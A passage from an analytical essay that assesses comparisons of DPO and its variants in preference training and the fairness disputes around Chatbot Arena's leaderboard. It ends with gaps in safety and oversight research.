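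Meng and colleagues took tuning more seriously than most, warning that earlier papers might have underestimated its importance and so reported weak baselines. They searched four learning rates for every method, three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. If they ran every combination, DPO had 12 attempts and SimPO had 48. Luck from the extra attempts would explain little of SimPO's lead over DPO. If all settings were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.2 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.7 points.

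The range of $\beta$ values searched for DPO is a bigger problem. The lowest was 0.01, but a later study found that 0.003 and 0.005 worked best for similar models on UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues had themselves noticed that a smaller $\beta$ could improve the Mistral base model's score.

### Eight methods with common tuning

That later study, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), came from the company T-Tech. It compared DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and four less familiar methods, but not KTO. The team trained Mistral 7B and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback. For each method they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and, in most cases, three or four learning rates.

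Comparing ORPO on the same footing required removing its SFT term, running it after a separate SFT stage and adding a $\beta$ setting. ORPO thereby lost its main convenience, the single training step. In a preliminary test on the 8-billion-parameter model, the original one-step ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Running only ORPO's preference term after SFT raised its win rate to 24.1%.

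The table gives the Arena-Hard results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with each method at its best settings. SFT alone scored 2.6%.

| Method | How it uses the two answers | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Compares them | 21.5% | 19.6–23.4 |
| ORPO (modified) | Compares them | 20.9% | 18.9–22.9 |
| IPO | Compares them | 19.1% | 17.5–20.6 |
| DPO | Compares them | 19.0% | 17.1–20.8 |
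| APO-Zero | Scores each alone | 17.3% | 15.5–19.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Scores each alone | 15.2% | 13.7–16.8 |
| NCA | Scores each alone | 15.1% | 13.6–16.7 |
| ASFT | Scores each alone | 13.5% | 11.9–15.0 |

SimPO's lead over DPO is 2.5 points, a third of the 7.5 points that Meng and colleagues reported for the closely related Llama 3 base model. If the errors are independent, a lead this small could be due to chance. DPO improved from 15.9% in the earlier paper to 19.0% here, while SimPO fell slightly. The base models differ a little, so tuning may not explain all of the change.

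Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. This slightly overstates the results, since SimPO and ORPO both scored higher than DPO on this test and SimPO had only one learning rate in this setup. The results show that any advantage over well-tuned DPO is too small to establish with 500 prompts.

There was a clearer difference between two families of methods. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO use only the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four methods separately push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every method in the first family beat every method in the second. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the family made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 70, which is the reported p-value of 0.014.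 Mistral 7B had the same split on both AlpacaEval win rates and on Arena-Hard. The smaller Llama showed no clear pattern.

If training raises the log ratios of both answers by the same amount, DPO's loss stays the same, but the loss of a method that scores each answer alone changes. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such methods use some of a model's limited capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt, even when the answers are already in the right order. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity to do this and still rank answers well, and on very hard tasks neither kind of method does well, so the difference should appear mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. Consistent with this, seven of the eight methods won over 90% of comparisons on an easy summarising task.

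They repeated the comparison on maths problems, where no model judge could influence the result. The two families did about equally well with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the methods that compare answers did better with a 14-billion-parameter one. KTO also treats each answer separately, so its losses to DPO in Meng and colleagues' table fit this pattern but aren't a test of it.

### Twenty methods on school maths

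*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested more methods on a narrower task. Li trained a Qwen 2.5 chat model with 1.5 billion parameters using DPO and 19 variants, running each method five times with different random seeds, which fix chance elements such as the order of the data. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K problems, and the score was its accuracy on 1,319 other GSM8K problems. The table shows the methods described above, and the spread is the standard deviation across the five runs.

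| Method | Average accuracy | Spread | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

A researcher who makes 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will probably find at least one false positive. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard, and only SimPO did significantly worse.

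The experiment did not prove that any variant is better than DPO, but it had little chance of detecting a moderate improvement, so the result is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem. With five runs and a spread like DPO's, a variant would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's lead has an uncorrected 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so it may well be real. Li's summary puts the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, but several differences in the full results are larger.

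SimPO probably did poorly because of its settings. Li used one learning rate for all the methods and didn't tune the variants individually. SimPO ran with $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5. With Li's values, the modelled preference for the chosen answer reaches 0.5 only when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by 5, which few real pairs could achieve. At that gap, a typical token of the chosen answer is about 150 times as probable as one of the rejected answer.

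Yet the same settings gave the best result at the larger scale of 7 billion parameters, where SimPO reached 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and SFT 76.4%. SimPO's lead over DPO is within sampling error for 1,319 problems. Much of its lead over SFT came from formatting, because the main score counts an answer only if it follows a required format. With a more lenient way of reading the answers, SimPO falls 4.9 points to about 81% and SFT rises 3.9 points to about 80%. Li's warning that small models are a poor guide to the best method for large ones is reasonable, but this reversal partly reflects a change in how well the models followed the required format.

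Li also discovered that a standard software component had been ignoring the seed and presenting the data in the same order every time. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. This is hard to reconcile with the different accuracies reported for those runs, so the spreads in the table are uncertain. After fixing the bug, Li repeated some of the other experiments. Two DPO runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed, scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

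A 4-point difference between two runs of the same method is as large as many claimed improvements. Meng et al. and Gorbatovski et al. report error bars for win rates, but these account for the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs. Differences between runs on a maths test may not carry over to win rates, but readers can't check this when a paper trains each method only once.

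### Data against algorithm

Lambert's view that data matters more than the algorithm came from experiments that he and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI later described in full. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, applied DPO to the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with 14 different preference datasets. They averaged the results of 11 benchmarks, grouped into six skills. The SFT model averaged 56.8 before DPO and between 51.5 and 61.0 after it, depending on the dataset. UltraFeedback produced the highest average.

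Models trained with PPO on five of the datasets scored an average of 0.7 points higher than models trained on them with DPO. They scored 2.9 points higher in coding but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

Comparing the 9.5-point range across 14 datasets with the 0.7-point average difference between two algorithms exaggerates the importance of data, because 14 options will nearly always show a wider range than two. The lowest scores came from two sets of Chatbot Arena votes, one of which cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without those two, the datasets ranged from 56.2 to 61.0. This 4.8-point range is still nearly seven times the average difference between the algorithms. However, PPO is not a DPO variant, so a new loss function could in principle matter more than this comparison suggests.

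Meng and colleagues made a more direct comparison by relabelling the Llama 3 chat model's answers with a stronger reward model and training again. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, a larger gain than replacing DPO with SimPO had given. SimPO's rose too, to 53.7%. Meng and colleagues write that better data made the methods more alike, and the raw win rates did become equal, but SimPO's length-controlled lead grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points.

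*When Data is the Algorithm* uses DPO throughout to compare datasets fairly, and notes that different training methods may need different data. The best dataset for DPO might therefore not be the best for KTO.

### How much the settings matter

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the loss function fixed and varied only DPO's learning rate and $\beta$. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the best of 16 combinations scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. That gap is larger than DPO's whole improvement over SFT, which was 176 points. With the worst settings, the model scored below its SFT starting point.

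SimPO's AlpacaEval leads over DPO convert to roughly 30 to 75 points on the same scale. Moderately bad baseline settings could create a lead that large without any change to the loss function, though a sensible researcher would not pick the worst ones. The models, prompts and judges also differ between the two comparisons.

Researchers who copy settings from an earlier paper instead of tuning their own risk poor results. Mahadik and colleagues took the settings that worked best on one preference dataset and used them on UltraFeedback. They were still the best for the smallest model, but the worst of those compared for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Settings also failed to carry over reliably between model sizes. Each setting was run only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

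A researcher who can't run a wide search over settings needs to know which method is likely to work well after a few attempts. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to answer this in _A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO_, which criticises the common practice of comparing a tuned new method with a baseline left at its default settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a safety and helpfulness dataset with many combinations of settings, using DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the answer's length. A reward model scored the trained models' responses to prompts from a different source.

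The methods were close at their best settings, where SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5%. At the 75th percentile of each method's settings, which a short search might find, DPO's answers beat SimPO's only 44.3% of the time. The length-adjusted DPO was also more stable than ordinary DPO.

This supports the view that SimPO is easier to tune, but the result depends on the ranges searched. DPO's $\beta$ ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran from 1.0 to 2.5. A wider range usually contains more bad settings. Ahrabian and colleagues say they widened each range until the results levelled off or became very unstable, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

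### Benefits other than a higher score

Defenders of the variants can reply that the best achievable win rate is the wrong test. A variant may still be worth publishing if it explains something about DPO, saves memory or is easier to use.

The argument from theory is the most convincing. IPO's analysis identified a real weakness in DPO's loss, whether or not IPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval. Gorbatovski and colleagues could separate methods that compare responses from those that don't only because researchers had proposed both kinds. KTO can learn from ratings of individual responses, which DPO cannot use, but a benchmark that gives every method the same preference pairs cannot show that benefit.

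The savings are modest. SimPO cut training time by about 20% and memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could use as little memory if programmers ran the reference model separately, though this wasn't standard practice. ORPO's single step removes the need for a separate SFT run, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that it lowered the win rate by about 9 points. A group that starts from a model with SFT already done would save nothing by using ORPO.

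Evidence on ease of tuning is mixed. Ahrabian and colleagues found SimPO more forgiving than DPO, but SimPO has an extra setting, $\gamma$, and Meng and colleagues list the need to tune it by hand as a limitation. Their best $\gamma$ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four original setups. When they switched to better labels, they used a $\gamma$ of 3 and a $\beta$ of 10, four times the highest $\beta$ in their original search. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reviews the variants and describes tuning as unavoidable and often resource-intensive for all of them.

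These benefits do not justify papers whose main evidence was a higher win rate. A paper that proposes a method for saving memory should compare the method's memory use with that of an efficient version of DPO, and a paper that claims easier tuning should report results from many settings, not only the best one.

### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers still introduce variants in much the same way. *LSC-DPO* (October 2026) trains on UltraFeedback and compares its method with ten earlier ones on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports a gain of about 6 points over all its baselines on Llama 3 8B. Such a result could be genuine, but to judge it, readers need to know how the researchers ran the baselines.

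The new method and the original should start from the same SFT model and use the same preference pairs. Researchers should give each method a similar number of tuning attempts, and if the best value lies at the edge of a search range, they should extend the range. They should choose settings on prompts separate from the test, to avoid picking settings that only happen to suit it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) selects settings for DPO and PPO on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without looking at AlpacaEval scores. Mahadik and colleagues add that the loss on held-out preference pairs can't replace judging answers, since selecting by that loss often led to poor settings.

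After choosing the settings, researchers should retrain each method with several new seeds and check that the seeds change the runs. They should test the new method and the original on the same prompts and report the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Repeating the comparison at a second model size and on at least one test with known answers would show whether the result holds more widely. If researchers try many variants, they also need to correct for the number of comparisons.

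A fair comparison takes far more compute than one training run. Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs took 24 to 48 GPU-hours each. Testing twelve settings for each of two methods, then running each method's best setting five more times, takes 34 runs, or about 800 to 1,600 GPU-hours before any evaluation. The Zephyr recipe made a single DPO run affordable for a university group, but showing convincingly that another method beats DPO remained expensive. Short trial runs could reduce the compute needed. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training was a useful, though imperfect, guide to the final ranking. Stopping all 24 tuning runs at that point and training only the best settings in full would cut the comparison's compute by about half.

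## Whether the rankings treated competitors equally

A fair comparison of training methods gives each one a similar number of attempts. On Chatbot Arena, some companies made many more attempts than their rivals. They entered several versions of an unreleased model under code names, saw how voters scored them, and then chose what to release.

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that a few large companies had gained an unfair advantage from this practice and from their greater share of the site's data. Eight of its thirteen authors worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the site, and the others worked at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The team had become suspicious after noticing that Cohere's open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles (comparisons between two anonymous models) than commercial models did. Arena's operators published a reply, and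 much of the argument that followed was about numbers from simulations.

### What the audit observed

The team combined old leaderboard tables, released votes and Cohere's own records, which together covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The released files contained no battles with unreleased models, apparently because the operators had removed them. To find those models, the team collected 5,864 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. The site does not count votes from battles in which a user asks this question.

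The team attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta and 10 to Google, based on the models' answers about who made them. All 27 of Meta's were on the site in March, just before it released Llama 4, and the team found 16 more Meta models on the separate leaderboard for images. They found none from an academic lab. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker, and another company might have had the most models in a different three-month period.

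The team could show that companies were able to pick the best of many tested versions. Because it could not see the scores of these models, it could not show how many points any company gained by doing so.

In its reply, Arena denied favouring any developer. It said that anyone could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, counting image models, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also said the practice was not secret, because its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

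Arena promised that a future policy would state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy was unclear on this. Cohere's researchers write that they learned of the practice only in November 2024, when they asked Arena's operators why Cohere's model appeared so rarely. Even if all developers were allowed to test several versions, those who knew this had an advantage.

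### Why the best of several versions looks too good

Chance affects every Arena score because each comes from a limited number of votes. A developer that enters ten models and publishes only the highest score will usually publish one that benefited from luck, whereas a single model's score is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose $N$ versions all have the same true score $R$, and their measured scores vary around it by chance, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The average value of the best measured score is then

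$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_N)\big] = R + c_N\, s$$

Here $\hat R_k$ is the measured score of version $k$, and $c_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. $c_N$ is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

A company can raise its score without making a better model by testing several versions and publishing only the highest score. If ten versions each have a true score of 1200, and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly the error after 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, the highest measured score will be about 1215 on average.

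The Cohere team tried this on the real site by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. With intervals of about 20 points either way, two copies of one model would typically differ by about 12 points. But a developer exploits this noise by publishing only the better result. Arena's stronger point is that its official ranks take the intervals into account, so the two copies may well have shared a rank.

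The excess also shrinks as people keep voting, because votes cast after the choice are not selected for good luck. In the example, 1,200 more votes on the chosen version would reduce the expected excess from 15 points to about 8, and 10,800 more votes instead of 1,200 would reduce it to 1.5. Arena calculated an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. A developer that mainly wants a high score on release day still benefits from the excess.

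### Where the 100 points came from

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a much larger figure from a simulation, in which testing just ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The team assumed that the scores of a company's versions were scattered around an average of 1200, then increased the number of versions the company could choose from. As Arena pointed out, the size of the gain depends almost entirely on how widely the scores are scattered, which the team chose themselves.

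Under the formula above, the paper's 100-point gain from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 50 points from twenty versions, which requires a standard deviation of only 27, so the two figures cannot come from the same assumptions.

Voting noise alone could produce a standard deviation of 65 points only if each version received about 30 votes. With many more votes, most of the spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions. If the voting error is 10 points, chance accounts for $10^2/65^2$, or about 2%, of the variation in scores. On average, all but about 2 points of the chosen version's 100-point lead over the company's average version would then reflect a real difference in how much voters like them.

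Arena similarly argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. That supports the accuracy of the scores, but it doesn't show that the competition was fair. A developer that has to guess which version voters will like can expect an average result, while one that can test ten versions gets the result of its best one. In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way.

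Two of the team's entries give a little evidence of how much real versions differ. Both were final candidates for the larger Aya-Vision-32B, and each had done well on different internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If that 38-point difference were typical, the standard deviation among versions would be about 34 points, and the best of ten would score roughly 50 points above the average. One pair is very weak evidence, but it suggests that choosing among versions can raise a score by more than the 11 points Arena calculated for luck alone.

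### Shares of votes and data

Companies got visitors' prompts from the site as well as votes. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. If another firm hosts the model, the developer may have only the public data and whatever it requests from Arena. At the time, a developer could request up to 20% of the records of its own model's battles.

The team estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models had fought.

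| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models (anyone can download the model) | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%. According to the paper, this was 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley, so those four institutions together had just under 1%.

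Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, and that the critics had reached 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The two open groups in the table add up to 38.6%, so the two sides barely disagree about the combined share of open models. That share is a poor measure of how academics fared, however, because large companies made many of the open-weight models.

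Some of the inequality came from how often the site showed each model. In the team's sample, the most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while those from Reka, a small start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. The 34% is probably too high because, like the best of several scores, it is a maximum that chance can inflate. The team had only about 150 battles a day, so a model with a steady 26% chance of appearing in each one would be expected to reach about 34% on its highest day, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference.

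Arena said it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. This need not distort the scores, since the site gives less weight to votes on pairs it shows often. But showing these models more often gives their developers narrower confidence intervals and more data to help them stay ahead.

The team also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing on the site, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models. The difference is fairly small and could arise without favouritism if the open models were older or weaker.

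Retirement can still make a score misleading, because visitors' questions change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A multilingual model that left the site early would have missed the prompts it was best at. The team simulated this with four models and two kinds of task, and the final order changed when one model left before the second task became common. They also simulated a site on which some groups of models hardly ever met, and the ranking again came out wrong. Neither simulation shows that the real leaderboard had the wrong order.

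### Training on Arena data

Data from the site is useful partly because visitors often submit the same prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company with one month's prompts already has some of the prompts that models will be tested on the next month.

The team estimated the benefit by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with supervised fine-tuning. They kept the amount of training the same and varied only the share of the data that came from Arena battles. They measured each copy's win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

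| Share of training data from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. The team regards this as a low estimate of the possible gain from such data, because they did not tune the training and they think large companies have five to ten times as much Arena data.

Arena replied that the experiment provides no evidence about Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge instead of human votes. The 112% is a gain on Arena-Hard, though readers of the paper's abstract could easily mistake it for a gain in Chatbot Arena score. But the two rankings agree closely, so a large gain on Arena-Hard is at least a reason to suspect that Chatbot Arena scores would rise too.

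The evidence for overfitting is weaker. The team took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the improvement was specific to Arena. But MMLU tests knowledge, and fine-tuning on conversations rarely adds much knowledge, whether or not it makes a model a better assistant. Arena battles may be better examples of conversation than the data they replaced. A test on chat prompts from another source would have been more informative.

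Dishonest voting also threatens any public ranking. Other researchers have shown that people could manipulate the Arena's ranking this way, but the audit did not cover dishonest voting.

### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

The best-known dispute over the site's rules came in April 2025, the same month as the audit. The leaderboard included a Meta model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which was not the version of Llama 4 Maverick that the public could download. LMArena, as the site was then called, said in a statement that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025), and that Meta's interpretation of the policy was not what it expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

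The experimental model's score may have been accurate, but people choosing a model to download would have read it as the score of a model they could use. This problem was different from publishing the best of several lucky scores. The site's published policy (LMSYS, 2024) already limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use through downloads, an API (a paid connection for software) or a public service. The incident showed that the site also needed to check that the listed model was the one released.

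Arena has since changed several rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, covers some of what the critics asked for.

| What the audit recommended | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers receive the results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
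| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Mostly equal chances, with new and leading models shown more often |
| List all retired models | A public list exists |

The most useful change is that Arena now marks the scores of models that developers tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. This deals with inflation by luck, if readers pay attention to the label, but it does not reduce the advantage of choosing among versions. The audit had recommended reducing that advantage by publishing every score and limiting private versions, but Arena adopted neither proposal.

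The policy also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

The rules on public data seem to have become looser. In its 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, so that anyone could reproduce it. The 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction of the data", although Arena says this is enough for an audit.

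### From student project to company

By then Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, two postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, had turned the site into a company with Ion Stoica, a professor who had advised the project. According to The Next Web (2026), they incorporated it in April 2025. The Llama 4 dispute and the audit came the same month, so the practices that the audit criticised began while the site was still a university project.

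Investors put $100 million into LMArena the following month, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In January 2026, Reuters reported that the company had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, three times its valuation about eight months earlier. The University of California's investment arm was one of the two lead investors, according to LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. In October 2026, the company, by then called Arena, raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). It also released an Alignment Index that month, meant to measure how AI departs from human values.

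Revenue grew even faster. The annual rate was $30 million in January 2026. Later that year, Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that it had passed $100 million within eight months of the company launching its service for businesses. He also reported more than 82 million votes in total, up from about 3 million at the time of the audit.

Arena works with AI companies to evaluate their models and also ranks those models publicly. This gives it a commercial reason to keep the largest developers content, but also a reason to protect its reputation for fairness, because its evaluations would be worth little without it. The audit contains no evidence that anyone paid for a better rank, but its data ends before Arena earned most of its revenue, so it can't show whether that revenue has affected the rankings.

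### How the inequality affected academics

Most academic models built with preference training were never listed on LMArena. Testing every model would have taken too many votes, and in its 2025 policy LMArena described its choice of models as "rather ad-hoc", based on what seemed to interest the community. The SimPO version of Gemma 2 9B was one of the exceptions. Academic groups that did get a model listed could usually test only one version, while Meta could test 27 in a month.

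Academics competed instead on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which served as automatic substitutes for Chatbot Arena's ranking. Private testing on Chatbot Arena, such as Meta's trials of Llama 4 versions, put university groups at a disadvantage there but did not directly affect comparisons like SimPO against DPO on AlpacaEval. The automatic scores are also open to selective reporting, however, and have no operator who could limit testing. A research group can run AlpacaEval on 50 versions of a model and publish only the best result. If the versions were equally good and their errors independent, that result would overstate the win rate by about 4 points, as much as SimPO's smallest reported lead over DPO.

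The site's released data mattered more to academics than a place in its ranking. Arena-Hard's prompts came from that data, and so did two of the preference datasets that Ivison and colleagues tested. The operators had released records of about 2 million battles by August 2024, but roughly 90% of these gave only the models' names, the winner, and labels for language and topic. Those records are enough to recalculate a ranking, but training a model requires the prompts and answers, and the main release that included them covered about 106,000 battles. The two vote datasets Ivison and colleagues tested were also poor training material, so academics' small share of votes may have hurt them less than the percentages suggest.

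University groups had less chance to check the site's fairness. Before releasing data, the operators removed repeated prompts and battles with unreleased models. The audit team could count the repeats because Cohere had kept the prompts sent to its own models, and they found the private tests only by collecting battles from the live site for three months. A university group working from the released files could have reproduced the published scores without learning that most of Meta's versions had been tested.

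## Which questions were asked and which were left out

Important problems can go unstudied even when a leaderboard has fair rules and accurate scores. Critics of the contest consider this the most serious objection. Wasting a month on a weak DPO variant does little harm compared with years in which few people study how chat models handle dangerous requests or whether they mislead users.

### Twelve papers on preference methods

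The table lists twelve papers from 2023 to 2026 that propose or compare ways of training on preference data. Eleven appeared earlier in discussions of UltraFeedback, length bias or comparisons of methods. The twelfth is *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from three Korean universities and the University of British Columbia. This is a convenience sample, and papers discussed because they bear on win rates will tend to report win rates. The counts therefore describe only these twelve papers, not the whole field.

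| Paper | Preference data | Models trained | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 (DPO) | Anthropic dialogues, Reddit summaries | Pythia-2.8B and others up to 6B | GPT-4 comparisons |
| Tunstall and colleagues, 2023 (Zephyr) | UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, four academic tests |
| Park and colleagues, 2024 (R-DPO) | Anthropic dialogues, Reddit summaries | Pythia-2.8B | GPT-4 comparisons |
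| Meng and colleagues, 2024 (SimPO) | UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, academic tests |
| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | UltraFeedback | Gemma | MT-Bench |
| Ivison and colleagues, 2024 | 14 datasets, including UltraFeedback | Tülu 2 13B | 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, safety and truthfulness |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, 2024 | A safety and helpfulness dataset | Phi-3 Medium | Reward model scores |
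| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026 | UltraFeedback, summaries, maths | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 3B to 14B | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, maths |
| Li, 2026 | The model's own answers to maths problems | Qwen 2.5 | School maths |
| Mahadik and colleagues, 2026 | UltraFeedback and others | Qwen3, up to 14B | Direct comparisons of answers |
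| Oh and colleagues, 2026 | UltraFeedback, Anthropic dialogues | Four models, 1.7B to 7B | Win rates, including for harmlessness, and seven capability tests |

Eight of the twelve papers trained models on UltraFeedback, and six reported results on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench or Arena-Hard. Of the six that reported none of these benchmarks, five compared methods using a judge or reward model. Only Li relied entirely on problems with known answers.

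Two papers, Ivison et al. and Oh et al., included safety among their main tests. Ahrabian et al. trained on safety data but compared the methods by a single overall reward. Two papers, Zephyr and Ivison et al., list a truthfulness test among their main results.

A much larger literature review by Liu and colleagues shows how far DPO's loss function shaped the field's questions. They derived the four branches of their taxonomy from the parts of that loss. The branches cover the data, the learning framework (such as whether the model trains on a fixed dataset or on fresh answers), the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model, and the properties of the finished model, such as length bias. The introduction cites harmful content, misinformation and stereotypes as reasons for this work, but no branch is named after such a problem. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because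 a survey of DPO would probably sort papers by the parts of DPO anyway.

### Questions that suited the shared setup

The Zephyr recipe let researchers change the loss function, the preference pairs or the judge and keep everything else the same. Changing the loss function produced DPO variants, and changing the pairs produced studies of data quality. Judges were even easier to study, because a researcher can add filler to a stored answer and have the judge evaluate it again without training anything. To measure a reward model's accuracy, a researcher only has to count how often it gives the chosen answer in a stored pair the higher score.

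All of this work needs a prompt, two written answers, and a label that a person or model can assign by reading them. Problems that don't fit this form were harder to study.

Harmful requests can be written as preference pairs, but the popular datasets left them out. The group behind Zephyr called itself H4, for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", yet Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they had not considered whether their model produced harmful outputs or gave illegal advice. They said this type of data was harder to curate because their method learns only from the outputs of publicly available models, and they left the subject to future work. A useful safety pair needs a dangerous prompt, an answer that complies and an answer that declines well. If all the available models refuse in similar words, there is little to compare. Researchers also need harmless prompts that look dangerous, or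 the model may learn to refuse those too.

UltraFeedback had GPT-4 rate answers on four criteria, including honesty, but a preference pair records only which answer was preferred overall. Suppose one answer gets 5 for instruction-following, 4 for truthfulness, 2 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, and another gets 3, 4, 5 and 3. The first has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.75, so it becomes the chosen answer although GPT-4 rated it much lower for honesty. Training on this pair pushes the model towards the less honest answer, and the binarized data doesn't show that the chosen answer scored lower on honesty.

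A preference pair can't capture effects that build up over months. If someone asks a chatbot every evening whether a minor symptom is serious, a warm, reassuring answer might win every comparison, yet the person might end up more anxious and more dependent on the chatbot. To study this, researchers would have to follow the same people for a long time and compare them with users of a different model. AI companies have users they could follow this way, but most university groups don't. Chatbot Arena had many visitors, but it recorded their votes on single conversations.

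Another gap is scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Visitors to Chatbot Arena already overlooked factual errors that graduate students found by looking things up, and the students would miss errors too on harder questions. Preference datasets are of little help here because their labels come from the same human judgement that is in doubt. Researchers can create an artificial test by giving non-experts questions that experts have already answered, but such questions are expensive to write.

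### How closely chat scores follow capability

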